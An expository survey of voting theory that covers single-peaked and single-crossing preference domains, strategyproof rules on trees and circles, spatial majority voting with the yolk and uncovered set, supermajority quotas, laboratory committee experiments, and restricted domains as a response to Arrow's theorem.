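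Some sets of rankings that are single-peaked on a circle are also free of majority cycles. *A family of Condorcet domains that are single-peaked on a circle* (Slinko, 2023) examines a family that Alexander Karpov defined by generalising Fishburn's alternating scheme. Fishburn's scheme alternates between the conditions "never first" and "never last" for the alternatives numbered 2 to m − 1, while Karpov's allows either condition for each of them. Choosing "never last" for all of them gives the single-peaked rankings on an axis, and choosing "never first" gives the single-caved ones.

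Karpov showed that every domain in this family fits a circle, and Slinko proved that each is a maximal Condorcet domain. The circle starts at 1, followed by the "never last" alternatives in increasing order, then m, then the "never first" alternatives in decreasing order. For Fishburn's nine rankings of a, b, c and d, the order around the circle is a, c, d, b. Sixteen rankings fit this circle, including the nine.

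With four or more alternatives, no single-crossing set that is also a maximal Condorcet domain is single-peaked on a circle. In the earlier example that starts abcd, acbd, acdb, adcb, the top two alternatives are a and b in the first order, a and c in the next two, and a and d in the fourth. An order's top two alternatives must be neighbours on the circle, so a would need three neighbours, but a point on a circle has only two.

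### Voters on a tree

We can also replace the line of voters with a tree. A profile is single-crossing on a tree if the voters can be placed at its points so that, for every pair of alternatives, the supporters of each form a connected group. A single link then separates the two groups. Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with the rankings abcd, acbd, abdc and bacd. The abcd voter is at the centre of a star, and each of the others differs from her by one swap. These voters cannot be arranged on a line. Each outer voter disagrees with all the others on some pair, so all three would have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

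With an odd number of voters, the majority relation is transitive and matches some voter's ranking. The reason is the same as for median graphs. For each pair of alternatives, the voters in the majority form a connected group. Any two of these groups overlap, so on a tree they all share a voter, who agrees with the majority on every pair. When the alternatives rather than the voters are arranged on a tree, the majority relation may not be transitive.

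A profile can stop being single-crossing on a tree when a voter leaves. If the abcd voter leaves, the other three still produce the majority ranking abcd, but none of them holds it, and they are no longer single-crossing on any tree. Puppe and Slinko show that the rankings on a tree form a maximal Condorcet domain only if the tree is a line. In the example, adding badc creates no new order on any triple.

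Arranging voters on a circle has the same problem as arranging alternatives on one, because the single-crossing condition then permits every profile over three alternatives. All six rankings satisfy it for every pair of alternatives when placed around the circle in the order abc, acb, cab, cba, bca, bac.

### Honest voting on trees

When preferences are single-peaked on a tree, some strategyproof rules treat all voters alike. The simplest are the "extreme rules" in Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*. Each rule has a fixed end point of the tree, and it selects the alternative closest to that end point in the smallest connected part of the tree that contains every voter's favourite. On a line, this is the leftmost or the rightmost peak. On a star with centre c and chosen end point x, the rule selects c if the voters' favourites are the end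 points y and z.

A voter cannot gain by misreporting her favourite. When the other voters' reports are fixed, she can move the outcome only along the path between the chosen end and the outcome that the others' favourites alone would give. If she reports honestly, the outcome is the point on this path nearest to her favourite. Any route from her favourite to another point on the path passes through this nearest point, so she likes it at least as much as any other outcome she could obtain.

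Conversely, Bhattacharya and Pramanik prove that extreme rules are all strategyproof only if preferences are single-peaked on the tree, provided that every alternative is the favourite in some permitted ranking. Suppose a voter's favourite is t and she prefers a to b, although b lies between t and a. If all the others report b as their favourite and the chosen end lies beyond a, she gets b by reporting honestly but a by claiming that a is her favourite.

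The rule that selects the Condorcet winner is also strategyproof on a tree when n is odd, and Vannucci notes that groups of voters cannot manipulate it either. Suppose that everyone in a group prefers d to the winner c, and let b be the neighbour of c on the path to d. They must all prefer b to c as well, because single-peaked preferences cannot rank b below both c and d. So the majority who prefer c to b are all outside the group, and the group cannot reverse that majority. As long as all ballots are single-peaked on the tree, the same majority also keeps c ahead of d.

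Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, describe all the strategyproof and onto rules (those under which every point can win) for choosing a point anywhere on a tree-shaped road network when voters care only about distance. Along each path of the tree, such a rule must act as a median of voters' favourites and phantoms, as in Moulin's theorem. Where two paths overlap, their medians must agree.

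### Why loops cause trouble

The median has no obvious counterpart on a circle, which has no left or right. One could cut the circle in the longest gap between the voters' favourites and take the median of the resulting line, but a voter could then move the cut to her advantage by misreporting her favourite. Suppose that three people want a daily call at 8:00, 13:00 and 22:00 Greenwich Mean Time. The longest gap is the ten hours from 22:00 to 8:00, so the median is 13:00. If the first person claims to want 6:00, the longest gap becomes the nine hours from 13:00 to 22:00. The median is then 6:00, which is two hours from the time she really wants instead of five.

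Schummer and Vohra prove that every onto strategyproof rule on a continuous circle is a dictatorship. Along any short arc, the rule must again act as a median with phantoms. On a line, a phantom limits how far a group of voters can pull the outcome towards them. On a circle, if a group can pull the outcome clockwise at all on one short arc, it gets its way completely on the next, because neighbouring arcs overlap and their medians must agree. The same holds for the arc after that, and so on around the circle. A phantom therefore cannot be at an intermediate point, and each group either always prevails in a given direction or never does. Schummer and Vohra deduce from this that the outcome is always some voter's favourite, and then that it is always the same voter's.

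If a network contains a loop and also has branches, a strategyproof rule can leave some power to more than one voter. For example, on a circle with one road leading off it, a rule can select the point on the circle closest to voter 1's favourite if anyone's favourite is on the circle, and otherwise select the favourite nearest the circle. This rule is strategyproof and voter 1 is not a full dictator, but she decides whenever all the favourites are on the circle.

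The number of points also matters on a circle with finitely many points, which Dokow, Feldman and colleagues (2012) study in *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles*. Voters again care only about distance. With 22 or more points, every onto strategyproof rule stays within one step of a particular voter's favourite. Smaller circles allow anonymous strategyproof rules, for two voters with up to 12 points and for three voters with up to 14 points or exactly 16. Three people choosing a day of the week can use the longest-gap rule, which is strategyproof with up to seven points if ties are broken clockwise. If a group is choosing one of the 24 hours of the day, an onto strategyproof rule must pick an hour within one hour of a particular person's favourite. The others can still have a small influence. For instance, her favourite could fix a two-hour block, and the others could vote on which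 of the two hours to use.

These exceptions depend on voters caring only about distance. Elkind and colleagues report that if voters may hold any ranking that fits a circle, every onto strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, for any number of points. A group can still draw lots to decide whose favourite wins, which gives nobody a reason to lie.

Some graphs with loops allow fair rules. Median graphs, where any three points have a unique median, include trees and squares but not longer circles. Suppose each of three voters likes points less and less along every shortest path from her favourite. On a square, this means she ranks the opposite corner last. Choosing the median of the three favourites is then strategyproof. Whatever a voter reports, the outcome lies on a shortest path between the other two favourites, and the outcome when she reports honestly lies on a shortest path from her favourite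 to every other outcome she could bring about.

However, this rule need not select a majority winner, and there may not be one. On a square with corners p, q, r and s in that order, let three voters have the rankings qrps, srpq and pqsr. The median of their favourites is p, but r beats p, q beats r and p beats q. The remaining corner, s, loses to both p and q.

Puppe and Slinko apply the same idea to graphs whose points are rankings. Using a 2007 result by Klaus Nehring and Puppe, they show that every closed Condorcet domain has a rich class of strategyproof rules, which includes Saporiti's rules for single-crossing preferences as special cases. The rankings on a tree of voters form such a domain. The table below is for an odd number of voters. Where it refers to voters on a line or tree, each voter may choose any of the rankings placed there.

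| Structure | Condorcet winner | Transitive majority relation | Strategyproof rules other than dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives on a line | always | always | yes |
| Alternatives on a tree that is not a line | always | not guaranteed | yes |
| Alternatives on a circle | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | none, unless preferences are restricted further |
| Alternatives on a square, opposite corner ranked last | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | yes |
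| Voters on a line | always | always | yes |
| Voters on a tree | always | always | yes |
| Voters on a circle | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

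## Majority rule over several issues at once

The square with no Condorcet winner is a small example of a problem that can arise whenever a group decides two or more issues together. If a council chooses its spending on both schools and roads, each possible budget is a point on a plane instead of a line.

### Ideal points on a plane

A voter's ideal point is the policy she likes best in a space with one dimension for each issue. Her preferences are Euclidean if, as with a single issue, she prefers whichever of two policies is closer to this point. With two issues, she is indifferent between all the points on a circle around her ideal point. The bisector of two policies x and y, the line of points equally far from both, replaces the midpoint used with a single issue. Each voter prefers the policy on her side of the bisector.

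Suppose three council members are choosing how much to change spending on schools and on roads, in millions. Member A wants no change, so her ideal point is (0, 0). Member B wants 4 million more for schools, (4, 0), and member C wants 4 million more for roads, (0, 4).

Black's theorem still applies along any straight line across the plane, where each member's peak is the point on the line nearest her ideal point. Miller (2014) points out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that different majorities can therefore favor moving a policy in different directions, but never in exactly opposite ones.

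### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a policy on a plane can survive every majority vote. If the number of voters is odd and their ideal points all differ, the policy must be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie on a straight line through the policy, on opposite sides of it.

Such a point x is a Condorcet winner. The voters who prefer a rival y all lie on y's side of the bisector of x and y. Since x is strictly on the other side, at most one voter from each pair can prefer y. The central voter prefers x, so y gets at most (n − 1)/2 votes.

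Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich published a related condition in 1972. A point is a median in all directions if no straight line through it has more than half of the ideal points on one side. If such a point x exists and the number of voters is odd, the majority relation ranks policies by their distance from x. Suppose x is closer to y than to z. The line through x parallel to the bisector of y and z has fewer than half of the ideal points on z's side. All the other voters are on y's side of the bisector, so y beats z. The voter at x is therefore a representative voter, like the median voter in a single-crossing profile.

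The two conditions are equivalent when the number of voters is odd and no two voters share an ideal point. If several voters share the central ideal point, the others don't have to pair off exactly.

Both conditions depend only on the directions in which voters lie from the centre. Suppose five voters have the ideal points (0, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The policy (0, 0) is a Condorcet winner, and it remains one if the fourth voter moves from (0, 3) to (0, 30). But if she moves sideways to (0.3, 3), the policy (0.1, −0.005) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two. There is then no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner must be some voter's ideal point, and each of the four outer voters has all the others on one side of her.

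Plott stated his condition for any smooth preferences, in terms of the directions in which voters want to move the policy. Later work extended it without making it much easier to meet. Slutsky's *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting* (1979) covers rules that demand more than a simple majority, and Schofield and McKelvey's *Generalized Symmetry Conditions at a Core Point* (1987) covers any voting rule. For a continuous population of voters, McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar's *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980) proves that, at an equilibrium, the share of voters who want to move within any cone of directions must equal the share who want to move within the opposite cone.

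Conditions on triples, such as value restriction, do not help with several issues either. In *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, Kramer (1973) showed that these conditions are incompatible with even modest differences of taste when voters choose from a space of policies. He thought they were probably about as restrictive, for most purposes, as requiring unanimity.

### From any policy to any other

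Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if preferences are Euclidean and no policy is unbeaten, then for any policies x and y there is a finite chain from x to y in which each policy beats the one before it by majority vote. The council can get from a small increase in both budgets, (1, 1), to large cuts in both in three votes. The table gives each member's distance from each policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Majority against the previous policy |
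|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | B and C |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | A and B |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | A and C |

All three members prefer (1, 1) to the last policy, so a vote between the two would return the council to (1, 1) and complete a cycle.

Each step almost reflects the policy in the line through two members' ideal points. The reflection of (1, 1) in the line through B and C is (3, 3), which would leave both members indifferent, but stopping slightly short of it leaves both a little better off. Repeating the three steps takes the council to (6.7, 6.7), then (6.7, −6.6), then (−6.6, −6.6), and so on outwards without limit. Once the policy is far enough from the members' ideal points, any chosen target beats it in a single vote.

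This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Member A's ideal point, (0, 0), loses to (1, 1) but beats (2.9, −2.8) with the votes of A and C. A can therefore get her ideal point by proposing (2.9, 2.9), then (2.9, −2.8), then (0, 0). This works only if she knows the other members' preferences and they vote on each pair without looking ahead. Member C, who supports the first proposal, ends up 4 from her ideal point instead of 3.16. If she had foreseen this, she would have voted to keep (1, 1).

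McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond Euclidean preferences. If each voter's preferences are continuous and no two voters have the same preferences throughout any small region, the cycle covers virtually the whole space, unless the preferences meet extremely restrictive conditions at the cycle's boundary.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem describes where a policy can go if preferences are smooth and the policy moves continuously, with a majority in favour at every moment. Miller notes that writers often confuse it with McKelvey's. In the example, B and C both gain as the policy moves from (1, 1) towards the line between their ideal points, but any move from that line makes at least one of them worse off. On a plane, continuous paths therefore stay essentially within the Pareto set, the policies that no unanimous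 vote could improve on, which here is the triangle between the three ideal points. In three or more dimensions, Schofield found that with an odd number of voters such paths can in general go almost anywhere.

### The yolk and the uncovered set

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe authors who concluded from such theorems that there could be no science of politics. But a cycle can include every policy without making them all equally likely. How far a vote can move the outcome depends on how far the voters' preferences are from meeting Plott's condition.

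A median line is a line with at most half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one in each direction. When Plott's condition holds, all the median lines pass through one point. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If its radius is r, a policy x beats any policy y that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre than x is.

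The proof uses the perpendicular bisector of x and y. For given distances of x and y from the centre, the bisector is closest to the centre when x and y are directly opposite each other across it, and its distance from the centre is then half the difference between the two distances. Half the difference is more than r, so the whole yolk is on x's side of the bisector. The median line parallel to the bisector crosses the yolk, so it is also on x's side. At least half of the ideal points are on this median line or on the side of it away from the bisector, and with an odd number of voters that gives x a majority.

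For the three council members, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with a radius of about 1.17. Each vote can move the outcome at most 2.34 further from the centre, so reaching a policy 100 away from the centre takes at least 43 votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the plane. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that an agenda-setter can do less when the yolk is smaller, and that it is much easier to move outcomes towards the centre than away from it.

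The yolk also explains why a small violation of Plott's condition has only a small effect. In the example with five voters, moving one ideal point by 0.3 shifts each median line by at most 0.3, so the radius of the yolk is at most 0.3. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, but every policy still beats any policy more than 0.6 further from the centre.

In simulations that Miller reviews, the yolk shrinks as the number of voters grows. With several hundred voters drawn at random from one distribution, its radius is about a quarter of what it is in small groups. The yolk can be much larger when voters' ideal points form clusters. Miller's example has 435 ideal points in two clusters of 218 and 217, which resembles the modern US House of Representatives. The large yolk lies next to the inner edge of the larger cluster. If one member of that cluster moved to the other, the yolk would jump to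 the other side.

Miller also proposed the uncovered set, first for finite sets of alternatives, as a prediction of where voting ends up. A policy x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. In an election between two candidates, a candidate with a covered policy could switch to one that covers it and still beat every opponent she would have beaten before. Forward-looking voters who vote on a fixed sequence of amendments also end up with an uncovered policy.

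If every voter prefers x to y, then x covers y, because any policy that y beats loses to x by at least the same majority. The uncovered set is therefore part of the Pareto set, so it does not include the cuts of 2.8 million. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered policy. McKelvey showed in 1986 that all uncovered policies are within 4r of the centre of the yolk, and in Miller's computer studies the boundary was usually about 2r to 2.5r from the centre.

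### Requiring more than a simple majority

Another response is to make the policy harder to change. Under a quota of k, a new policy replaces the current one only if at least k of the n voters prefer it. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg 1979) covers the case where the possible policies form a closed, bounded, convex set in d dimensions and preferences are continuous and convex. It shows that an unbeaten policy is guaranteed if and only if k is greater than dn/(d + 1), which is half of the voters on a line, two thirds on a plane and three quarters in three dimensions.

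For Euclidean preferences, a short geometric argument shows that this quota is enough. For each group of k voters, take the smallest convex region that contains their ideal points. A policy outside one of these regions is beaten, because the nearest point of the region is closer to all k members' ideal points. A policy inside all the regions is unbeaten. If k voters preferred a rival, their ideal points would all lie on the rival's side of the bisector between the two policies, and so would their whole region, which therefore could not contain the original policy.

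On a plane, with k above 2n/3, any three groups have at least one voter in common, because each group leaves out fewer than n/3 voters. Their regions therefore all contain that voter's ideal point. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite number of convex regions on a plane share a point, all the regions share one. In d dimensions, the same argument uses d + 1 groups.

A lower quota can fail. If the voters form three equal camps at the corners of a triangle, then for every policy there is another that two thirds of them prefer.

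Greenberg also derived a version for m alternatives that need not lie in any space. If voters may hold any ranking, the quota must exceed (m − 1)n/m. For example, if four voters have the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by three votes to one, so a quota of three is too low.

These bounds allow for the worst possible spread of voters. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) instead restrict individual preferences and their distribution in the population, so that voters have enough in common. They show that a 64% quota then eliminates all cycles, whatever the number of dimensions. In *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), they prove under more general conditions that no rival can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite policy.

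In the simplest case, voters have Euclidean preferences and their ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region in d dimensions. The share of voters who prefer any given rival to the mean ideal point is then at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. This bound is 50% on a line, about 56% on a plane and about 58% in three dimensions, and it rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as d increases.

On a plane, the worst region is a triangle. Its mean point is a third of the way from each side to the opposite corner, so a line through this point parallel to a side cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height and four ninths of the area. The voters in the remaining five ninths are between the line and the side, and nearly all of them gain from a slight move towards that side.

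The limit of 63.2% also applies to uneven populations if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution. A population split into three separate camps violates this assumption, and a 64% rule cannot stabilise it.

A higher quota also makes it harder for the group to replace an outdated policy. In practice, the quota may not have to be very high for an unbeaten policy to exist. In Miller's two examples with 435 voters, one with a single cloud of ideal points and one with two clusters, a quota of 230, or 53%, is enough.

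### Voting on one issue at a time

Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that the rules of an institution can create stable outcomes where majority preference alone would not. One such rule lets a proposal change only one issue. Gerald Kramer had analysed voting of this kind in 1972. Under this rule, a group whose members have Euclidean preferences chooses their median ideal level on each issue.

Council members A, B and C want 0, 4 and 0 for schools and 0, 0 and 4 for roads, so majority voting on each issue separately gives (0, 0). B and C both prefer (1, 1), but the council never votes between the two policies.

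The outcome depends on how the group defines the issues. Suppose the members vote on the total increase and on how much more schools should get than roads. The totals they want are 0, 4 and 4, and the differences are 0, 4 and −4. The medians are a total of 4 and a difference of 0, which gives (2, 2). This is halfway between the ideal points of B and C, whereas voting on schools and roads separately gave A what she wanted.

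Euclidean preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's ranking of the possible levels on one issue does not depend on the levels of the others. A council member who cares mainly about keeping total spending at 4 million does not have separable preferences, because the more the council spends on schools, the less she wants to spend on roads. Her vote on schools therefore depends on how much she expects the council to spend on roads.

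Another difficulty arises if the group's decisions constrain each other. A majority may accept one claim and a majority may accept a second, while a majority rejects the statement that both are true. If the group votes on the statements in turn and accepts whatever its earlier decisions imply, the order of the votes determines its final position. *The Condorcet set* examines this procedure for many kinds of linked yes-or-no questions. A version of McKelvey's theorem holds for some of these kinds but not others.

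### Single-peaked preferences on several issues

In 1993 Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti extended single-peakedness to several issues, each with its own axis. A policy b lies between a different policy a and a voter's favourite if, on every issue, the level in b is between the levels in the other two policies or equal to one of them. With two issues, b is then in the rectangle that has a and the favourite as opposite corners. Preferences are multidimensional single-peaked if every voter prefers b to a whenever b lies between a and her favourite. With one issue, this is Black's condition. With two yes-or-no issues, the four policies are the corners of a square, and each voter ranks the corner opposite her favourite last.

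Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved that every onto strategyproof rule for these preferences decides each issue separately, using a generalised median. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, it is a median with phantom voters on each issue, as in Moulin's theorem.

Such a rule is strategyproof because, as on a single axis, a lie can only leave the outcome on an issue unchanged or move it directly away from the voter's favourite level. The outcome of an honest vote therefore lies between her favourite and any outcome she could get by lying, so she prefers it.

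Taking the median on each issue gives members no reason to misreport their ideal points, but it can produce an outcome that every member likes less than some alternative. Suppose that each of three projects can receive between 0 and 1 million, and that the three members' ideal points are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The medians give every project the full million. With Euclidean preferences, all three members would rather spend two thirds of a million on each project, because that outcome is 0.82 from each ideal point, while the medians' outcome is 1 from each.

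The restriction does not prevent cycles either, as the square example showed. With several dimensions, it may barely restrict preferences. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with at most 2^(2^(d−1)) alternatives is single-peaked in d dimensions, under a variant of the definition that allows the alternatives to be placed anywhere in the space. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any profile on four alternatives, and three for any profile on 16.

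### Committees in the laboratory

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested these theories on groups of five people who chose a point on a blackboard. Each person had an ideal point and earned more money the closer the group's choice was to it. Anyone could propose a new point, and the process ended when a majority voted to adjourn. When the ideal points met Plott's condition, the groups ended at or near the Condorcet winner, and it predicted the results better than any other theory tested. Results differed considerably between high and low stakes.

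In another series, the ideal points did not quite meet Plott's condition, so no policy was unbeaten, but the groups still finished close to where the winner had been. This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which concerns the votes that are possible. It also fits the theory of the yolk, because the central participant's ideal point had moved only slightly, and the yolk's radius cannot exceed the distance it moved. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups with a large yolk.

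Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated both configurations with 49 groups of five students and varied how the voting ended. A vote to adjourn and a 15-minute limit led to similar results. When one participant, the chair, decided when to stop, voting could go on for more than three times as many rounds, and outcomes favoured the chair. However, chairs who held out for more rounds got no closer to their ideal points than other chairs.

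In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann had the same committees make many decisions in a row. Their choices moved away from the Condorcet winner over time, even though no other policy could beat it in a direct vote. The committees did not behave noticeably differently when no such winner existed.

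## Restricted domains as a way out of Arrow's theorem

Majority cycles are one instance of the impossibility that Arrow proved for ranked voting methods in general. If voters' rankings come from a suitable restricted domain, majority voting can meet all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. The value of this solution depends on which domains are suitable and whether a group's preferences are likely to fall within one.

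### Majority rule on a single-peaked domain

Suppose the number of voters n is odd and at least three, and each voter may hold any ranking that is single-peaked on a fixed axis. Majority voting then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Ordering holds because single-peakedness rules out cycles, and the weak Pareto principle and independence hold on any domain. Non-dictatorship needs a new check, because a smaller domain might leave a voter whom the others can never outvote. It holds here because any given voter might rank the alternatives from left to right along the axis while everyone else ranks them from right to left. Both rankings are single-peaked, and the others outvote her on every pair.

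If n is even, ties can make the majority relation intransitive. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, avoid this by adding n − 1 phantom voters with fixed single-peaked rankings. The number of ballots is then odd, so the majority relation is transitive. The real voters outnumber the phantoms, so a unanimous preference still prevails. For the profile bac, bac, cba, cba, phantoms with the rankings abc, cba and bca give the majority ranking bca, because abc and cba cancel out and bca breaks the ties.

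### Which domains allow any acceptable rule

Other rules might succeed on domains where majority rule fails. Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, asked which sets of strict rankings allow at least one rule that meets Arrow's remaining conditions when each voter may hold any ranking in the set.

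They first proved that the answer is the same for any number of voters, as long as there are at least two. If two voters have an acceptable rule, a larger group can use it by letting two of its members decide. Conversely, an acceptable rule for four or more voters can be turned into a rule for one voter fewer by merging two voters, so that they always cast the same ballot. At least one such merger gives an acceptable rule, because if every merger produced a dictator, the original rule would have had one too. Going from three voters to two takes a few more constructions, such as fixing the third voter's ballot.

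With two voters, a rule only has to settle disagreements, and independence lets us describe it by the pairs on which voter 1 prevails. The ordering condition links these pairs. Suppose that voter 1 prevails when she prefers x to y, and that the domain contains the rankings xyz and yzx. If voter 1 holds xyz and voter 2 holds yzx, the group must put x above y, and it must put y above z because both voters do. It must therefore put x above z, so voter 1 also prevails when she prefers x to z.

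If every ranking is possible, steps like this spread a voter's power from one pair of alternatives to every pair, which makes her a dictator. Kalai and Muller call a domain decomposable if power can be divided between two voters so that all these steps hold and neither voter wins every disagreement. They prove that a domain allows an acceptable rule exactly when it is decomposable.

Single-peaked domains are decomposable. The rankings xyz and yzx are both single-peaked on an axis only if y lies between x and z. So if x is to the left of y, it is also to the left of z, and the power to rank a left-hand alternative above a right-hand one never extends to ranking a right-hand alternative above a left-hand one. One acceptable rule for two voters ranks the left-hand alternative of each pair higher unless both voters prefer the right-hand one. This is majority rule with one added phantom voter,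 who ranks the alternatives from left to right.

Kalai and Muller also proved that a domain allows a strategyproof rule without a dictator exactly when it is decomposable. Their result assumes that voters can submit only rankings from the domain and that the winner stays the same when losing alternatives drop out. Busetto and Codognato (2009) give an example with infinitely many alternatives in which the result fails.

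Avoiding a dictator is a low standard, because a rule without one can still ignore all but two voters. Suppose everyone ranks a, b and c above d, e and f, but voters may order each group of three in any way. One voter could then decide the order of a, b and c, and another the order of d, e and f. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions too. Blair and Muller, in *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, characterise the domains that allow rules in which every voter has some power.

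### Economic domains

Economists usually assume that people prefer more to less, and that if someone likes two packages of goods at least as much as a third, she also likes any mixture of the two at least as much. These assumptions still allow enough disagreement for Arrow's theorem to hold. Suppose a council chooses between three packages of schools and roads: (1, 6), (3, 3) and (6, 1).

- A voter who cares mostly about one of the two goods ranks (3, 3) second.
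- A voter who adds up the two amounts ranks (3, 3) last, because its total is 6 and the others' is 7.
- A voter who judges a package by whichever good it has less of ranks (3, 3) first.

A voter's slight preference for schools or roads determines how they rank the other two packages, so all six rankings are possible. Arrow's theorem therefore applies even if we consider only these three packages, and any rule that meets his other conditions makes one voter a dictator over them.

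In 1979 Kalai, Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed when such local dictators must be the same voter. Two triples that share a pair of alternatives must have the same dictator, because two voters cannot both dictate the result on one pair. If chains of overlapping triples connect all the pairs on which voters can disagree, and every voter has the same set of possible preferences, one voter is the dictator everywhere. This argument does not apply to single-peaked domains, because voters there can never rank a triple in all six ways.

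Dividing private goods needs a separate analysis because selfish people are indifferent between divisions that give them the same share, which restricts the preferences they can have. *Characterization of the Private Alternative Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions* (Kalai and Ritz, 1980) covers this case. Eric Maskin had shown in 1976 that with two or more private goods, no acceptable rule exists under the usual economic assumptions if one slightly strengthens Arrow's independence condition.

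Le Breton and Weymark conclude that some version of Arrow's impossibility typically holds on the domains that interest economists, unless the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. The results are more mixed if the group only has to choose from the feasible alternatives, without fully ranking the alternatives.

### Majority rule and its rivals

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, compare majority rule with all other voting rules. They say that a rule works well on a domain if it satisfies five axioms there:

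- Pareto and anonymity, as in Moulin's theorem: the rule respects unanimous preferences and treats all voters alike.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- Independence: a winner still wins if some losing alternatives drop out.
- Generic decisiveness: there is exactly one winner, except when the ratio of supporters on some pair takes one of finitely many exceptional values, such as 1 for a tie.

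They assume a population so large that exact ties are negligible, rather than making the usual assumption that n is odd. An earlier version, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Unanimity Rule* (Maskin and Dasgupta 2003), instead required generic transitivity, meaning that the collective preference must be transitive outside such exceptional cases.

Majority rule works well exactly on the domains that contain no Condorcet cycle, which are Sen's value-restricted domains. The theorem has two parts. First, if some voting rule works well on a domain, majority rule does too. Second, suppose a rule ever disagrees with majority rule on a domain where majority rule works well, leaving aside the rule's exceptional cases. Then there is some domain on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

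To prove the first part, suppose that a rule works well on a domain that contains abc, bca and cab. Divide the voters into equal groups, choosing the number of groups so that no exceptional ratio arises, say ten. Suppose first that when one group disagrees with the other nine about two alternatives, the nine win.

1. Give one group the ranking abc, one group bca and eight groups cab.
2. Only one group prefers a to c, so a cannot win against both rivals. Only one group prefers b to a, so b cannot win either. Hence c wins.
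3. By independence, c also beats b. Since two groups prefer b to c, two groups lose to eight.
4. Moving another group from cab to bca shows in the same way that three groups lose to seven, and so on, until nine groups lose to one. This contradicts the assumption that the nine win.

If one group instead wins against nine, the mirror image of this argument also ends in a contradiction.

For the second part, suppose a rule chooses b over a although 60% of voters prefer a. Let 40% of voters have the ranking cba, 20% cab and 40% acb. Everyone prefers c to b, so b cannot win, and a cannot win because it would lose to b. So c wins and must also beat a, and 60% of voters prefer c to a. The rule therefore follows the majority on one pair and the minority on another, which violates neutrality. The full proof uses two cycle-free domains to relabel the alternatives, and the rule must fail on one of them.

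The Borda count, Arrow's points system, works well on far fewer domains. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that it works well only if, in every triple, all voters agree on the place of one alternative: first, middle or last. The domain abcd, cbad meets this condition because d is always last and b is always between a and c. The domain abcd, bcad, dabc does not, although it contains no cycle.

| Candidates | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Points for d | Borda winner | Majority winner |
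|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 298 | 345 | 245 | 112 | b | a |
| a, b, d | 247 | 245 | – | 108 | a | a |

Voters prefer a to b by 51 to 49 whether or not c stands. Under the Borda count, b wins only because c stands, though c comes nowhere near winning. The Borda count does not work well even on a single-peaked domain, because there need not be a member of each triple that all voters rank in the same place.

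Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, add strategyproofness, for groups as well as individuals. On any domain where some rule satisfies all the axioms, majority rule is then the only one that does. Suppose 60% prefer a to b and another rule picks b. If a third of a's supporters claimed to prefer b, the percentages would be reversed and a would win by neutrality, so those supporters would gain by lying.

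### Can a constitution rely on a restriction?

Arrow assumed that a group must choose its rule before it knows its members' preferences. A constitution cannot dictate what people will want, so assuming a restricted domain seems unjustified.

A domain restriction can be best defended as a prediction about the preferences people have in a particular setting. Dasgupta and Maskin give examples from elections. In the 2000 US presidential election, a supporter of Al Gore might have ranked either Ralph Nader or George W. Bush second, but was unlikely to prefer Pat Buchanan, who stood further right, to Bush. In France in 2002, polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates, which is close to a never-middle condition.

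Such predictions do not have to be exact. Suppose that 951 of 1,001 voters have rankings that are single-peaked on one axis. The majority relation among these 951 is transitive, and the other 50 voters cannot reverse any majority with a margin of more than 50 votes. A few exceptions can therefore make the overall majority relation intransitive only when some pairwise vote is close.

A restriction that holds for one issue may fail for the next. A council whose members have single-peaked preferences on tax rates may have no common axis when it chooses a library site. The robustness theorem partly solves this problem. If any voting rule would work well on the next issue, majority rule will too, so the group does not need to know which restriction will hold.

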